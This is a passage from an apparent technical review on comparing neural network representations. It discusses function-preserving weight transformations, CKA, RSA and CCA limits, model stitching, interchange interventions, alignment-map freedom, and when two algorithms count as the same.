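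Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way in which this can happen in a two-layer linear network. Such a network computes $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$, and its hidden activations are $h = W_1 x$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$, and replace $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. Then

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)\,x = W_2W_1\,x,$$

so the output stays the same for every input, but the hidden activations change from $h$ to $Qh$. If $R$ is the old representation, with one row per input, the dot products between inputs change from $RR^\top$ to $RQ^\top QR^\top$. They stay the same if $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, but generally not otherwise.

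This change only rewrites the information in the layer, so it alters CKA and RSA but not CCA. A different change adds information. Suppose the task is to output $x_1$, and the hidden units are

$$h_1 = q\,x_1 + g\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = k\,x_2 .$$

The output $\tfrac1q h_1 - \tfrac{g}{qk}h_2$ equals $x_1$ for any $g$ and any non-zero $q$ and $k$. The irrelevant input $x_2$ enters both units, and the output weights cancel it. They can do this only if $x_2$ also appears separately from $x_1$ somewhere in the layer. Irrelevant inputs also affect CCA. Two networks that both output $x_1$ but carry different irrelevant inputs, $x_2$ and $x_3$, have a CCA of only 0.5.

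The general formula of Braun and colleagues includes both kinds of change. It also allows arbitrary weights for input directions that never occur in the data and for patterns of hidden activity that never arise. To show how much freedom this gives, they took a task of placing items in a hierarchy and found a perfect solution whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. They also took a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits and adjusted its activations on 1,024 training images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

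They also moved linear networks at random among solutions that compute the same function and compared the results. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. When they used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's, the accuracy of the predictions depended more on the type of solution than on whether the functions matched.

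These results count against using the arrangement of activations alone to infer that two networks compute the same function. They don't affect the strictest form of the second view, because it compares only the functions, not the hidden activations.

### Why noise in the weights removes unused information

Unused information does have a cost if the weights are unreliable. Suppose every weight has a small independent error with variance $s^2$. In a linear network that otherwise makes no mistakes, the expected squared error is approximately

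$$s^2\Big(N_o\,\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $N_o$ is the number of outputs. The first term arises because errors in the output weights multiply the hidden activations. The second arises because errors in the input weights pass through the output weights.

With two independent inputs of variance 1, the network with hidden layer $(x_1, 0)$ has an expected error of $(1+2)s^2 = 3s^2$. The network with hidden layer $(x_1, 3x_2)$ has an expected error of $(10+2)s^2 = 12s^2$, four times as much. The outgoing weight from $3x_2$ should be zero, but noise makes it non-zero, which adds some of $x_2$ to the output.

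Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to this noise all have the same dot products between inputs, and that the training data determine those dot products. They call such representations task-specific. Noise in the inputs does not have this effect. The damage it does depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so it harms both networks in the example equally.

ReLU networks trained on digits from eight random starts showed a similar pattern. Adding idle units, or duplicating or rescaling existing ones, did not change the function the networks computed, but it made their accuracy fall faster when noise was added to the weights. Duplication did less harm because the errors in the copies partly averaged out.

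This supports the first view on the condition that training or evolution favoured robustness to weight noise. The arrangement of activations can then reveal the function, but researchers have to show that the condition holds. They also need to know exactly what was favoured, because minimising the total squared weights produces a unique arrangement too, and it can differ from the one most robust to noise. Two task-specific networks with the same function may therefore not match perfectly.

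### Addition, duplication and scaling

Theiss and colleagues extend this analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They prove that a broad class of function-preserving changes affects hidden activations through only three operations and their inverses:

- **Addition** puts in new units whose combined effect on the output is zero.
- **Duplication** copies a unit and divides its outgoing weight among the copies.
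- **Scaling** multiplies a unit's activations by a number and divides its outgoing weight by the same number. ReLU networks allow any positive number.

Each unit adds one term to the matrix of dot products between inputs. If $f_\ell$ lists the activations of a feature that the function requires, and $u_k$ those of an auxiliary feature that cancels out or has no outgoing weight, then

$$RR^\top = \sum_\ell \gamma_\ell\, f_\ell f_\ell^\top + \sum_k \gamma'_k\, u_k u_k^\top .$$

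The coefficients $\gamma_\ell$ and $\gamma'_k$ are positive. In a ReLU network, scaling can give them any positive values, so the required features can become a negligible part of the total but never disappear.

The linear CKA between XOR networks A and B is 0.04. If we add copies of B's two hidden units to A and give them outgoing weights of zero, A still computes the same function, but its CKA with B rises to 0.92. Tripling the activations of the added units raises it to 0.999.

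Theiss and colleagues derive bounds on the similarity scores that a network can reach without changing its function. They fix a set of inputs and a reference arrangement, such as one from a brain recording, and measure similarity as the correlation between the network's dot products and the reference's. Adding units to a ReLU network widens the range of reachable scores, up to a limit. The limit depends on the inputs, the reference and the activation function, but not on what the network computes.

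When the $P$ inputs are affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), the limits are −1 and 1. Networks with any function can then come as close as one likes to matching or reversing any reference. This is the usual case when there are no more inputs than input dimensions plus one. A width of

$$N^* + \frac{P(P-1)}{2} - 1$$

is always enough, where $N^*$ is the smallest width that these changes can reduce the network to. For 100 images, that means at most 4,949 extra units.

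Choosing the version with the smallest total squared weights removes most of this freedom. Under certain conditions, the auxiliary features disappear, each required feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output, and only one arrangement remains, however wide the network is. All six XOR solutions that Theiss and colleagues found meet these conditions. Their theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, and they do not claim that it includes every change that preserves the function. It shows which networks are possible but does not predict which ones training produces.

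Stitching can draw on information that the source network does not use, as Grant's imaginary counting network showed. Here, a linear map can feed the idle copies of B's units in the enlarged A into B's output stage, so the stitch works even on the input (2, 0), where A and B give different outputs. Model Alignment Search and interchange interventions avoid this problem because they also test swaps within A, where changing the idle units has no effect.

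### When nearly equal outputs leave different representations

The last hidden layer of a language model may have no room for unused information. Many classifiers and language models assign a probability to each answer $y$ by

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ contains the $M$ activations of the last hidden layer, and $g(y)$ is a vector for the answer. If differences between the answer vectors cover all $M$ dimensions, and so do differences between the activations, no direction is unused. Two such models that give identical probabilities for every input must then have last layers related by an invertible linear map.

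This condition requires a network to have more possible answers than its last hidden layer has dimensions. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 possible next tokens, far more than the number of dimensions in its layers. A digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units has only ten possible answers, so at least 1,014 directions in its last hidden layer have no effect on the output.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, ask what happens when the probabilities are nearly but not exactly equal. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Their theorem states that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, given at least $M+1$ answers, there are two models with a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ whose last layers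 are far from any linear match. The main construction has three steps:

1. Give all the answer vectors the same length but different directions, and put the activations for each input closest to the vector for its correct answer.
2. Build a second model in which the answers have exchanged directions, and move the activations accordingly.
3. Lengthen the answer vectors in both models. Both then give nearly all the probability to the same answer, so the divergence approaches zero, but the activations do not change.

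In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the last layers never exceeded 0.001.

The models still differ in how they rank improbable answers. For a picture of a cat, one model might give probabilities of 0.9999 to cat, 0.00009 to dog and 0.00001 to truck, while the other swaps the last two probabilities. The divergence is only about 0.0002, although their probabilities for dog and truck each differ by a factor of nine.

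Nielsen and colleagues found a similar exchange in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the same network twice, with only two units in the last hidden layer. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other they lay between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between the two runs was only 0.55.

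This pair shows that models with similar performance can have different arrangements, but it does not demonstrate the theorem itself, because the divergence between the two models was about 1.1. On a geometric average, one model gave its own predictions about three times the probability that the other gave them. Two dimensions are also unusually few, which makes it easy for clusters to end up with different neighbours.

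To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues replaced the divergence with a distance that gives improbable answers as much weight as probable ones. Its central term, for an answer $y$, is

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi_y}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi'_y}\right]},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the two models' probabilities. The scale $\psi_y$ is the standard deviation, over inputs, of $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)$ for a fixed reference answer $y_0$, and $\psi'_y$ is the same for the second model. The full distance takes the largest such term, along with similar terms for variation across answers and for differences in scale. Under conditions slightly stricter than the one above, a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ guarantees that the dissimilarity between the representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$.

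Since this dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, the guarantee is informative only when $\varepsilon < 1/(2M)$. This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for a layer of 768 units. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, so the theorem gives no useful bound on its dissimilarity. In smaller experiments on artificial data, wider networks had both smaller distances and more similar representations, even where the guarantee did not apply.

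These findings count against versions of the second view that accept approximately equal outputs without specifying which differences they tolerate. Two networks can agree on the top answer, or have a small KL divergence between their outputs, without arranging their representations similarly. The findings don't rule out exact equality of function as a definition, and in these last layers it implies that the representations are the same up to a linear map.

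### Used information that hardly shows

The first view also has the opposite problem, since information essential to the output can take up very little of a layer's activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained four-layer networks on lists of 32 binary numbers. Each network had to report an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The features were statistically independent, each determined one output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

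In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature for only about 5%, even though the two played equal roles. CKA weights each component by roughly the square of its variance, so a tenfold difference in variance becomes about a hundredfold difference in weight.

Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since it narrowed when the networks learned the hard feature first. Another part came from looking only for the final value in the networks' activity. A network can compute whether a value is odd or even through different intermediate steps, and this measure misses the activity devoted to those steps. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and trained the hard feature first, the gap vanished. So the 5% may understate how much activity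 the hard computation takes up.

The imbalance can still make comparisons between networks misleading. In RSA, networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard features were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs.

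This is a problem for RSA, CKA and other measures that use variance as a sign of importance. Weighting all directions equally would not solve it, because in a network with two outputs, only two directions in the last layer affect behaviour, and the many irrelevant ones would have most of the influence on the measure.

Interventions can detect the hard feature however weak its signal is, so the third view's definition is unaffected, but applying it is less reliable. Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers usually choose where to intervene with methods that favour high-variance signals, so they may never test the hard feature. A strong intervention on one mechanism can also hide the contribution of another.

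### Computing with encrypted activations

Homomorphic encryption, which calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it, is a more extreme example. A toy version hides each number by adding a secret key and keeping the last three digits. With the keys 417 and 862, the numbers 5 and 9 become 422 and 871. These add up to 1293, which is cut to 293. The keys add up to 279 in the same way, and subtracting 279 from 293 gives the right answer, 14. Full schemes can also multiply, so they can run any calculation built from additions and multiplications.

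Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to argue that a system's computations need not be visible in its representations. Each step of the original calculation has an encrypted counterpart, and decrypting the result of that counterpart gives the original value. But the encryption is designed to prevent anyone without the key from recovering the content. A system could therefore follow an orderly algorithm while the distances between its activations reveal nothing about the algorithm's variables.

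The encrypted and ordinary systems would be different under the first view, and also under the third view if it permitted only linear alignment maps. They could count as the same under the third view if it allowed maps that decrypt the activations, or under a comparison of functions once the final output is decrypted. The example proves only that such a system is possible. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many uses, which may be one reason brains and trained networks tend towards simpler formats.

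### Could unused information matter later?

Those who count unused information can argue that it may matter on new inputs or after retraining. The argument about new inputs is weak, because a unit whose outgoing weights are zero cannot affect the output on any input while the weights stay fixed. Braun and colleagues show that, in two-layer linear networks, achieving the lowest possible error on a second dataset constrains only the network's overall input-output function, so the hidden activations on the original data give no information about performance on the second.

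A network can have a unit that affects its output only on new inputs. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$ is zero on all four XOR inputs but 2 on (2, 2). Activations recorded on the XOR inputs would not reveal what this unit does, so the example favours comparing functions on every input over comparing arrangements of recorded activations.

Retraining gives the reply much more force. Suppose gradient descent retrains the idle-unit networks to output $x_1+x_2$ instead of $x_1$. Let $w=W_2W_1$ be the current function and $w^*$ the desired one. With independent inputs of variance 1, a small training step changes $w$ in proportion to

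$$(w^*-w)\,W_1^\top W_1 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2\,(w^*-w).$$

The coefficient of $x_2$ in the output initially grows at a rate of $9+1=10$ in the network with $3x_2$ in its hidden layer, and at a rate of $0+1=1$ in the network without it. The two networks compute the same function, but the first begins learning the new task ten times faster. The matrix $W_1^\top W_1$ also determines the dot products between hidden activations, which CKA compares. So in this example, the unused $3x_2$ matters for predicting retraining even though it has no effect on current behaviour.

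Unused information gives this advantage only if it is relevant to the new task. An idle unit carrying $3x_3$ would not help the network learn $x_2$. Lampinen and colleagues say that biases in representation can bias later learning, but neither their remark nor the calculation shows how often unused information makes a practical difference in ordinary networks.

An experiment could remove the unused information without altering the function:

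1. Train 20 digit classifiers from different random seeds, each with 1,024 units in the last hidden layer.
2. Make three versions of each. Leave one intact. In another, remove every direction in the last hidden layer that does not affect the ten outputs. In the third, fill those directions with activity from an untrained network, scaled to the same total variance.
3. Check that all three versions give identical outputs, including on images unlike the training data.
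4. Retrain all the weights on new tasks, such as judging how slanted a digit is or how thick its strokes are. Choose the best learning rate for each version separately, and count how many examples it needs to reach a fixed accuracy.
5. Include a task that the ten outputs already solve, such as telling odd digits from even ones, where removing unused information should make little difference.

Retraining only the output weights would be a poor test, because the version without the unused information could not recover it and would almost certainly do worse. Retraining all the weights lets the earlier layers supply the information again, so the test can measure how much having it from the start helps.

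If the intact and reduced versions learn equally fast, that removes the first view's best reason for counting unused information. If the intact version needs clearly fewer examples than both other versions, knowing that networks compute the same function is not enough to predict how fast they retrain. If the intact and refilled versions learn equally fast and both beat the reduced one, the benefit comes from having extra activity to build on, not from anything the original training put there.

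If the intact version did better, that would show that unused information matters, but not that a similarity measure captures it. To test the measure, the researchers would compute CKA on the unused directions alone for every pair of intact networks, and check whether it predicts how closely their learning speeds match across the new tasks. CKA would have to improve on predictions made from the networks' outputs. If it did, someone choosing a network to retrain would have reason to compare unused information, though someone who only wanted to run the network unchanged could still ignore it.

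## How freely may one network be translated into another?

All three views compare networks through alignment maps. On the first view, the permitted maps are those that leave the similarity measure unchanged, such as rotations for CKA. On the second, they are the maps that a stitch may learn, and on the third, they are maps from activations to an algorithm's variables. Each view needs a rule about which maps to permit, and changing that rule can reverse the conclusion about whether two networks perform the same computation.

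Suppose one network's hidden layer is $(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently. The table gives the strictest familiar class of maps that turns this layer into another and back.

| Other layer | Strictest class that matches it |
|---|---|
| $(x_2,\; x_1)$ | reorderings |
| $\big(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\; \tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\big)$ | rotations and reflections |
| $(x_1,\; 3x_2)$ | invertible linear maps |
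| $(x_1,\; x_2+x_1^2)$ | invertible nonlinear maps |
| $(x_1,\; 0)$ | none, because $x_2$ is lost |

Each class includes the ones above it. Researchers who permit no map must call the first pair different, although only the units' labels differ. Those who permit every invertible map must call the first four pairs the same. Two researchers can therefore agree that arrangement is what matters and still disagree about most of this table.

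### When a layer has more units than inputs

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure can't distinguish wide layers if it ignores all invertible linear maps, even though these maps seem like a natural limit on translation because the next layer's weights can cancel any of them. Let $R$ and $R'$ be two representations of the same $N$ inputs in layers of $D$ units, with $D \ge N$. Suppose each has full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. If the measure $m$ ignores invertible linear maps, then $m(R, R'') = m(R', R'')$ for every third representation $R''$.

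The proof constructs a map that turns $R$ into $R'$:

1. Add $D-N$ rows $K$ to $R$, independent of one another and at right angles to the existing rows. The result is a square, invertible matrix.
2. Do the same to $R'$ with rows $K'$.
3. Define
$$A = \begin{pmatrix} R \\ K \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} R' \\ K' \end{pmatrix}.$$
This matrix is invertible, and the first $N$ rows of the equation give $RA = R'$.
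4. The measure ignores $A$, so $m(R, R'') = m(RA, R'') = m(R', R'')$.

For example, a layer of three units might respond to a cat with (1, 0, 0), a dog with (1, 0.1, 0) and a truck with (0, 0, 1). In another network, the responses to the dog and the truck are swapped, so the cat lies next to the truck. An invertible linear map turns one arrangement into the other, so the measure has to treat them as identical. CCA first subtracts each unit's mean, which removes one dimension, so for CCA the problem already arises at $N-1$ independent units.

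The theorem does not apply when there are more inputs than units, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some image networks have layers with more units than there are images in the training set. Testing the map on new inputs also helps, since a map built to fit $N$ inputs may not fit others.

There is no easy compromise between rotations and invertible linear maps. Allowing rotations and a separate rescaling of each unit already allows every invertible linear map, because each such map consists of a rotation or reflection, a rescaling of each unit, and another rotation or reflection. Kornblith and colleagues allow only rotations, reflections and overall scaling, partly because of how networks learn. If the starting weights favour no direction, training on rotated activations leads to the same range of outcomes as training on the original ones, whereas a general linear map can change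 the outcome. This is a better reason than convenience, but it applies to gradient descent from such starting weights, not to how a trained network uses its activations.

### Stitches that succeed too easily

A stitch has to work on new inputs, so the theorem does not directly apply to it, but it can still be too free. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small image classifiers of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10. For every ordered pair of networks, they stitched each block of layers in the sender to each block in the receiver. The stitches were convolutions, which apply the same linear map at every position in the image. They expected each layer to match one or two layers at about the same depth.

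Stitching worked whenever the sender's layer was at least as deep as the receiver's, relative to the depth of each network. A layer near the end of one network could therefore replace a layer near the start of another. Stitching from early layers to late ones generally failed. Stitches to and from untrained networks mostly failed too, so the maps were not powerful enough to learn the whole task. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also suggests stitching from an untrained network to measure how much the map itself has learned.

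Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. The late layer may hold little except the image's class, and the stitch may only have to pass that on. Or the stitch may "hack" the receiver by giving it unnatural activations that happen to lead to the right answer. To test for hacking, they trained other stitches to reproduce the receiver's usual activations. The ordinary stitches' outputs were usually further from those activations, but by less than the researchers had predicted, so they drew no firm conclusion. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that stitches trained on the task can produce activations far outside the receiver's normal range, and that these stitches fail to identify corresponding layers.

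Requiring success in both directions would rule out most of these distant matches, but only if the maps are simple. Almudévar and Ortega note that a perfect map from a layer's input to its output always exists, namely the layer itself. If a stitch can be as complex as all the blocks it skips, early layers can also replace late ones, and every layer of a network counts as the same as every other.

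Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that used different information. They gave each handwritten digit class its own background colour, so that a network could classify the images by shape or by colour. One network had been trained on digits with random backgrounds and could use only shape. Another had been trained on plain coloured squares, with no digits. When a linear stitch trained on the coloured digits fed the colour network's representations into the shape network, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

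The colour network might have passed on some shape information by accident, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured squares, with a receiver that had learned only grey digits. The stitched network scored 100%, against 99% for the receiver on its own task. They then replaced the sender with random noise grouped into ten clusters, and stitching still succeeded. They also stitched together networks trained on unrelated tasks, such as recognising birdsong and classifying photographs.

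The argument behind Kornblith and colleagues' theorem suggests why this is possible. A linear map can send ten linearly independent cluster centres to any ten points. If there are ten points from which the later layers produce the ten answers, the stitch only has to send each cluster to the point for its class. Success then shows that the sender separates the ten classes, but very little about how.

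The inputs are also part of the problem. On digits whose colour no longer matches their shape, a stitch from the colour network would still rely on colour and fail. But the experiment with noise shows that requiring a stitch to be linear is not enough to make the test strict.

Other researchers have tried to restrict the stitch by changing its training objective. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* recommends training it to match the receiver's usual activations directly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that this can be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that don't affect later layers. Hernandez and colleagues' results support that objection. Their directly matched stitches did not reach high accuracy even after 30 passes through the data, while ordinary ones needed only four. As a compromise, the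 2025 paper trains the stitch so that the receiver's activations look normal at every layer from the stitch to the last hidden one.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

The third view seems better protected, because an algorithm makes detailed predictions about what each swap will do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this protection disappears when the alignment map can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task passes every interchange intervention on every network that performs the task:

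1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as all finite strings of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

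The second assumption fails for XOR network A, whose hidden layer responds identically to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Sutter and colleagues show that it almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail when a language model has far more possible outputs than dimensions, but they cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

The earlier task of adding three digits shows roughly why the theorem is true. Suppose a network adds $y$ and $z$ first, and someone tests the algorithm that starts with $x+y$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute $x+y=3$ from them and store the result in its own coordinate. A swap changes the 3 to 9, and the map then has to turn the altered coordinates back into activations. No real input produces this combination of coordinates, so the map can assign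 it any activations that lead to the output 12. The network therefore passes the test even though the map computed $x+y$.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. They used reversible networks, whose calculations can be run backwards, and added layers to make the maps more flexible. Their language model experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the task with sentences like the one about John and Mary. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order or in reverse.

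With flexible maps, untrained models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although only the two larger models later learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn it around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only late in training, and their score rose at roughly the same time as the model's accuracy on the task.

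The untrained models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so these results go beyond the theorem. False matches with untrained models are also easier to guard against, because checking the unaltered network exposes them. When nothing is swapped, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the untrained model gives its usual wrong answers. This check doesn't help when a network performs the task by a different algorithm, which is the case the theorem covers.

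The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the required map. In a smaller test, a network's task was to detect whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Flexible maps scored well for two algorithms that compare the objects within a pair, but only about 50% for an algorithm that first copies one object. Sutter and colleagues attribute the low score to maps that were still not flexible enough.

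### Learning the limit from a population

Neuroscientists have a practical reason to care about the limit on translation, since no two brains match cell for cell. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed basing it on how much freedom is needed to translate between real individuals. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) defines the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of maps that translates between the members of a population as accurately as possible. One class is stricter than another if the other contains all its maps and more.

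The definition calls for a search over all possible classes, which nobody can yet do. Thobani and colleagues compared a few familiar ones:

1. Record the responses of several individuals to the same stimuli, in the same brain area or network layer.
2. For each class, fit maps between individuals on some stimuli, and measure how well they predict responses to others.
3. Check that the maps do not match different areas equally well.
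4. Choose the class that does best on both counts, and use it in both directions to compare a model with the brain.

For step 3, let $a$ be the average dissimilarity between a recording and recordings of the same area in other individuals, and $b$ the average dissimilarity to recordings of other areas. The specificity score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, the score is 0.75. The score can fall when the maps are so strict that everything looks different (for example, $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.9$ give 0.22) or so free that everything looks alike (for example, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$ give 0.5).

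The first population consisted of copies of one image network trained from different seeds. Linear maps translated well between the weighted sums that units receive, but only moderately well between the activations that units produce. The difference comes from the function each unit applies, which was softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Thobani and colleagues therefore undid the softplus, applied a linear map, and put the softplus back:

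$$\hat r' = \sigma\big(W\sigma^{-1}(r) + c\big).$$

Here $r$ contains one network's activations, $\hat r'$ contains the predicted activations of the other, and $\sigma$ is softplus. The fitted part, $W$ and $c$, is still linear. This class predicted much better than linear maps and also had higher specificity. A seven-layer network used as the map predicted little better and made layers harder to tell apart. Soft matching, which pairs up individual units, did worse on both prediction and specificity. The best limit in this population therefore lay between the strictest and the freest, and it depended on how the units work.

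In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of this class again predicted best. In brain scans of people, ordinary linear maps did best, possibly because each measurement averages over too many cells to show the activation function's effect. So the class this procedure selects can depend on the recording method as well as the brain.

Linear maps from models to human brain scans had failed to distinguish a model whose units have positions on a simulated cortical sheet from models without such a layout. Maps in the opposite direction, from the scans to the models, distinguished them clearly and favoured the model with the layout, in agreement with earlier evidence.

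### Do the individuals share a mechanism?

The procedure assumes that the members of a population compute in the same way, so any differences between them are irrelevant. A definition of sameness is supposed to settle, among other things, whether this assumption is true.

Suppose that every network in a population has a layer with the values $(x+y,\; y,\; z)$, in an order that depends on the seed. The strictest class of maps that translates between them contains only reorderings, so it excludes a network with $(x,\; y,\; y+z)$, which adds $y$ to $z$ instead of to $x$. If half the population had this second layer, the class would also have to include the map that subtracts the second unit from the first and adds it to the third. The excluded network would then count as a normal member because the population had changed, even though the network itself had not.

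Artificial networks give reason to doubt the assumption. Ding and colleagues' language models differed only in their fine-tuning seeds but behaved very differently on misleading sentence pairs. Smith and colleagues' networks all had the same design and scored over 98% on the coloured digits, but some used shape and others colour. That difference, however, came from their training data rather than chance.

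Thobani and colleagues' results give the assumption some support. If individuals differed in mechanism as much as brain areas do, a class that aligned the individuals would probably have confused the areas. But individuals could still differ in mechanism by less than areas do, as two ways of adding three numbers may. The test also assumes that the boundaries between areas are known. Thobani and colleagues accept that networks trained from different seeds may not vary in the way real brains do.

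One could test the assumption on the permutation detectors that Sun and Toneva built from six known algorithms. Researchers would estimate the class first from networks that share one algorithm and then from a mixture of all six. If the two classes agree, and both reject translations between different algorithms, a hidden mixture of mechanisms may do little harm. If the mixture gives a looser class that accepts those translations, the method is safe only where researchers already know that the individuals share a mechanism. Without that knowledge, they can still use it to check whether a model could pass for a member of the population, which is enough for predicting recordings.

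### Linearity, complexity and new interventions

Most researchers allow only linear maps. This is partly justified because the next layer's weights could apply any linear map. Linear maps also helped to separate the sorting algorithms from the counting ones in Sun and Toneva's test. But they accepted Smith and colleagues' noise and missed part of the similarity between Thobani and colleagues' networks. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some networks store some quantities nonlinearly. They are inclined to trust linear maps because the scores followed the model's own progress, but they admit they cannot justify this formally. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

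A second approach permits complex maps but penalizes their complexity. Researchers had the same debate about how powerful a probe may be, and one proposal was to count the bits needed to describe the probe plus the bits needed to correct its errors. The same count can be applied to alignment maps. Suppose a linear map is right on 90% of yes-or-no trials, and a nonlinear map is always right but takes 3,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the linear map's errors takes about 0.47 bits per trial. With 1,000 trials, the corrections take 469 bits, so the linear map has the lower total. With 10,000 trials, they take about 4,690 bits, so the nonlinear map does. Which map is preferred therefore depends on how much data the experimenter collected. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate about probes was never settled. Their own results still give this approach some support, because the map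 needed for a perfect score became simpler as the model learned the task.

A third approach doesn't restrict the maps, but tests them on interventions unlike those used to fit them. The untrained models got their perfect scores on new sentences that reused names from the fitting data. When Sutter and colleagues fitted maps on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. A map that has memorised what to do for each name should fail this way, but a map that has found a variable the network uses should still work. The experimenter still has to decide how different the new interventions must be. New names are a mild change, while even a correct map might fail on a new language.

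One experiment on the permutation detectors could compare these approaches with the population method. The experimenter would fit each kind of map to the same interchange interventions between pairs of networks and hold out some kinds of swap for testing.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Linear maps accept nearly all pairs with the same algorithm and reject nearly all others | linearity by convention |
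| Linear maps reject many pairs with the same algorithm, but those pairs need much simpler nonlinear maps than the others do | a penalty for complexity |
| Flexible maps fit every pair, but work on new kinds of swap only when the algorithm is the same | testing on new interventions |
| The strictest class that translates between networks with one algorithm rejects the others, with fewer errors than linear maps make | learning the limit from a population |

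Sun and Toneva trained these networks to respond to interventions as a known program does, which may have led them to encode the variables in an unusually simple way. If linear maps do best here, that result would need to be confirmed on networks trained in the ordinary way. We don't know what algorithms those networks use, so the test would have to be whether an edit to one network has the predicted effect in the other.

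## How finely should algorithms be told apart?

Sun and Toneva's permutation detectors use six algorithms, or two if we only distinguish sorting from counting. Under the third view, whether two detectors perform the same computation therefore depends on how finely we distinguish algorithms, so we have to decide which differences matter.

### Euclid's algorithm, or algorithms

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that holds between two programs exactly when they express the same algorithm. In *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that no such relation exists, even for ordinary step-by-step programs.

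One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual version replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller one. For 12 and 30, the remainder is 6, which divides 12, so the answer is 6. Another version only subtracts, going from (12, 30) to (12, 18), (12, 6) and (6, 6). Euclid used subtraction, and most mathematicians would call both versions Euclid's algorithm. But the subtracting version is slower, and a child who can't yet divide can use it.

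Whether the two versions become the same program when translated into a simpler language depends on how that language handles division. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program. If the machine uses long division in decimal notation, they stay different.

The answer also depends on what the programs are for. A program that computes $f(g(x))$ can store all of $g(x)$, which is fast but takes a lot of memory, or recompute each character of $g(x)$ whenever it needs it, which is slow but takes little memory. This difference may be crucial on a small computer but unimportant on a large one.

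Even one person with one purpose may not judge sameness of algorithms by an equivalence relation. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack has one paper, and insertion sort if all the papers are in one stack. A slight change in stack size hardly seems to make a new algorithm, but enough slight changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. Sameness of algorithm is then not transitive, just as sameness based on a similarity threshold is not.

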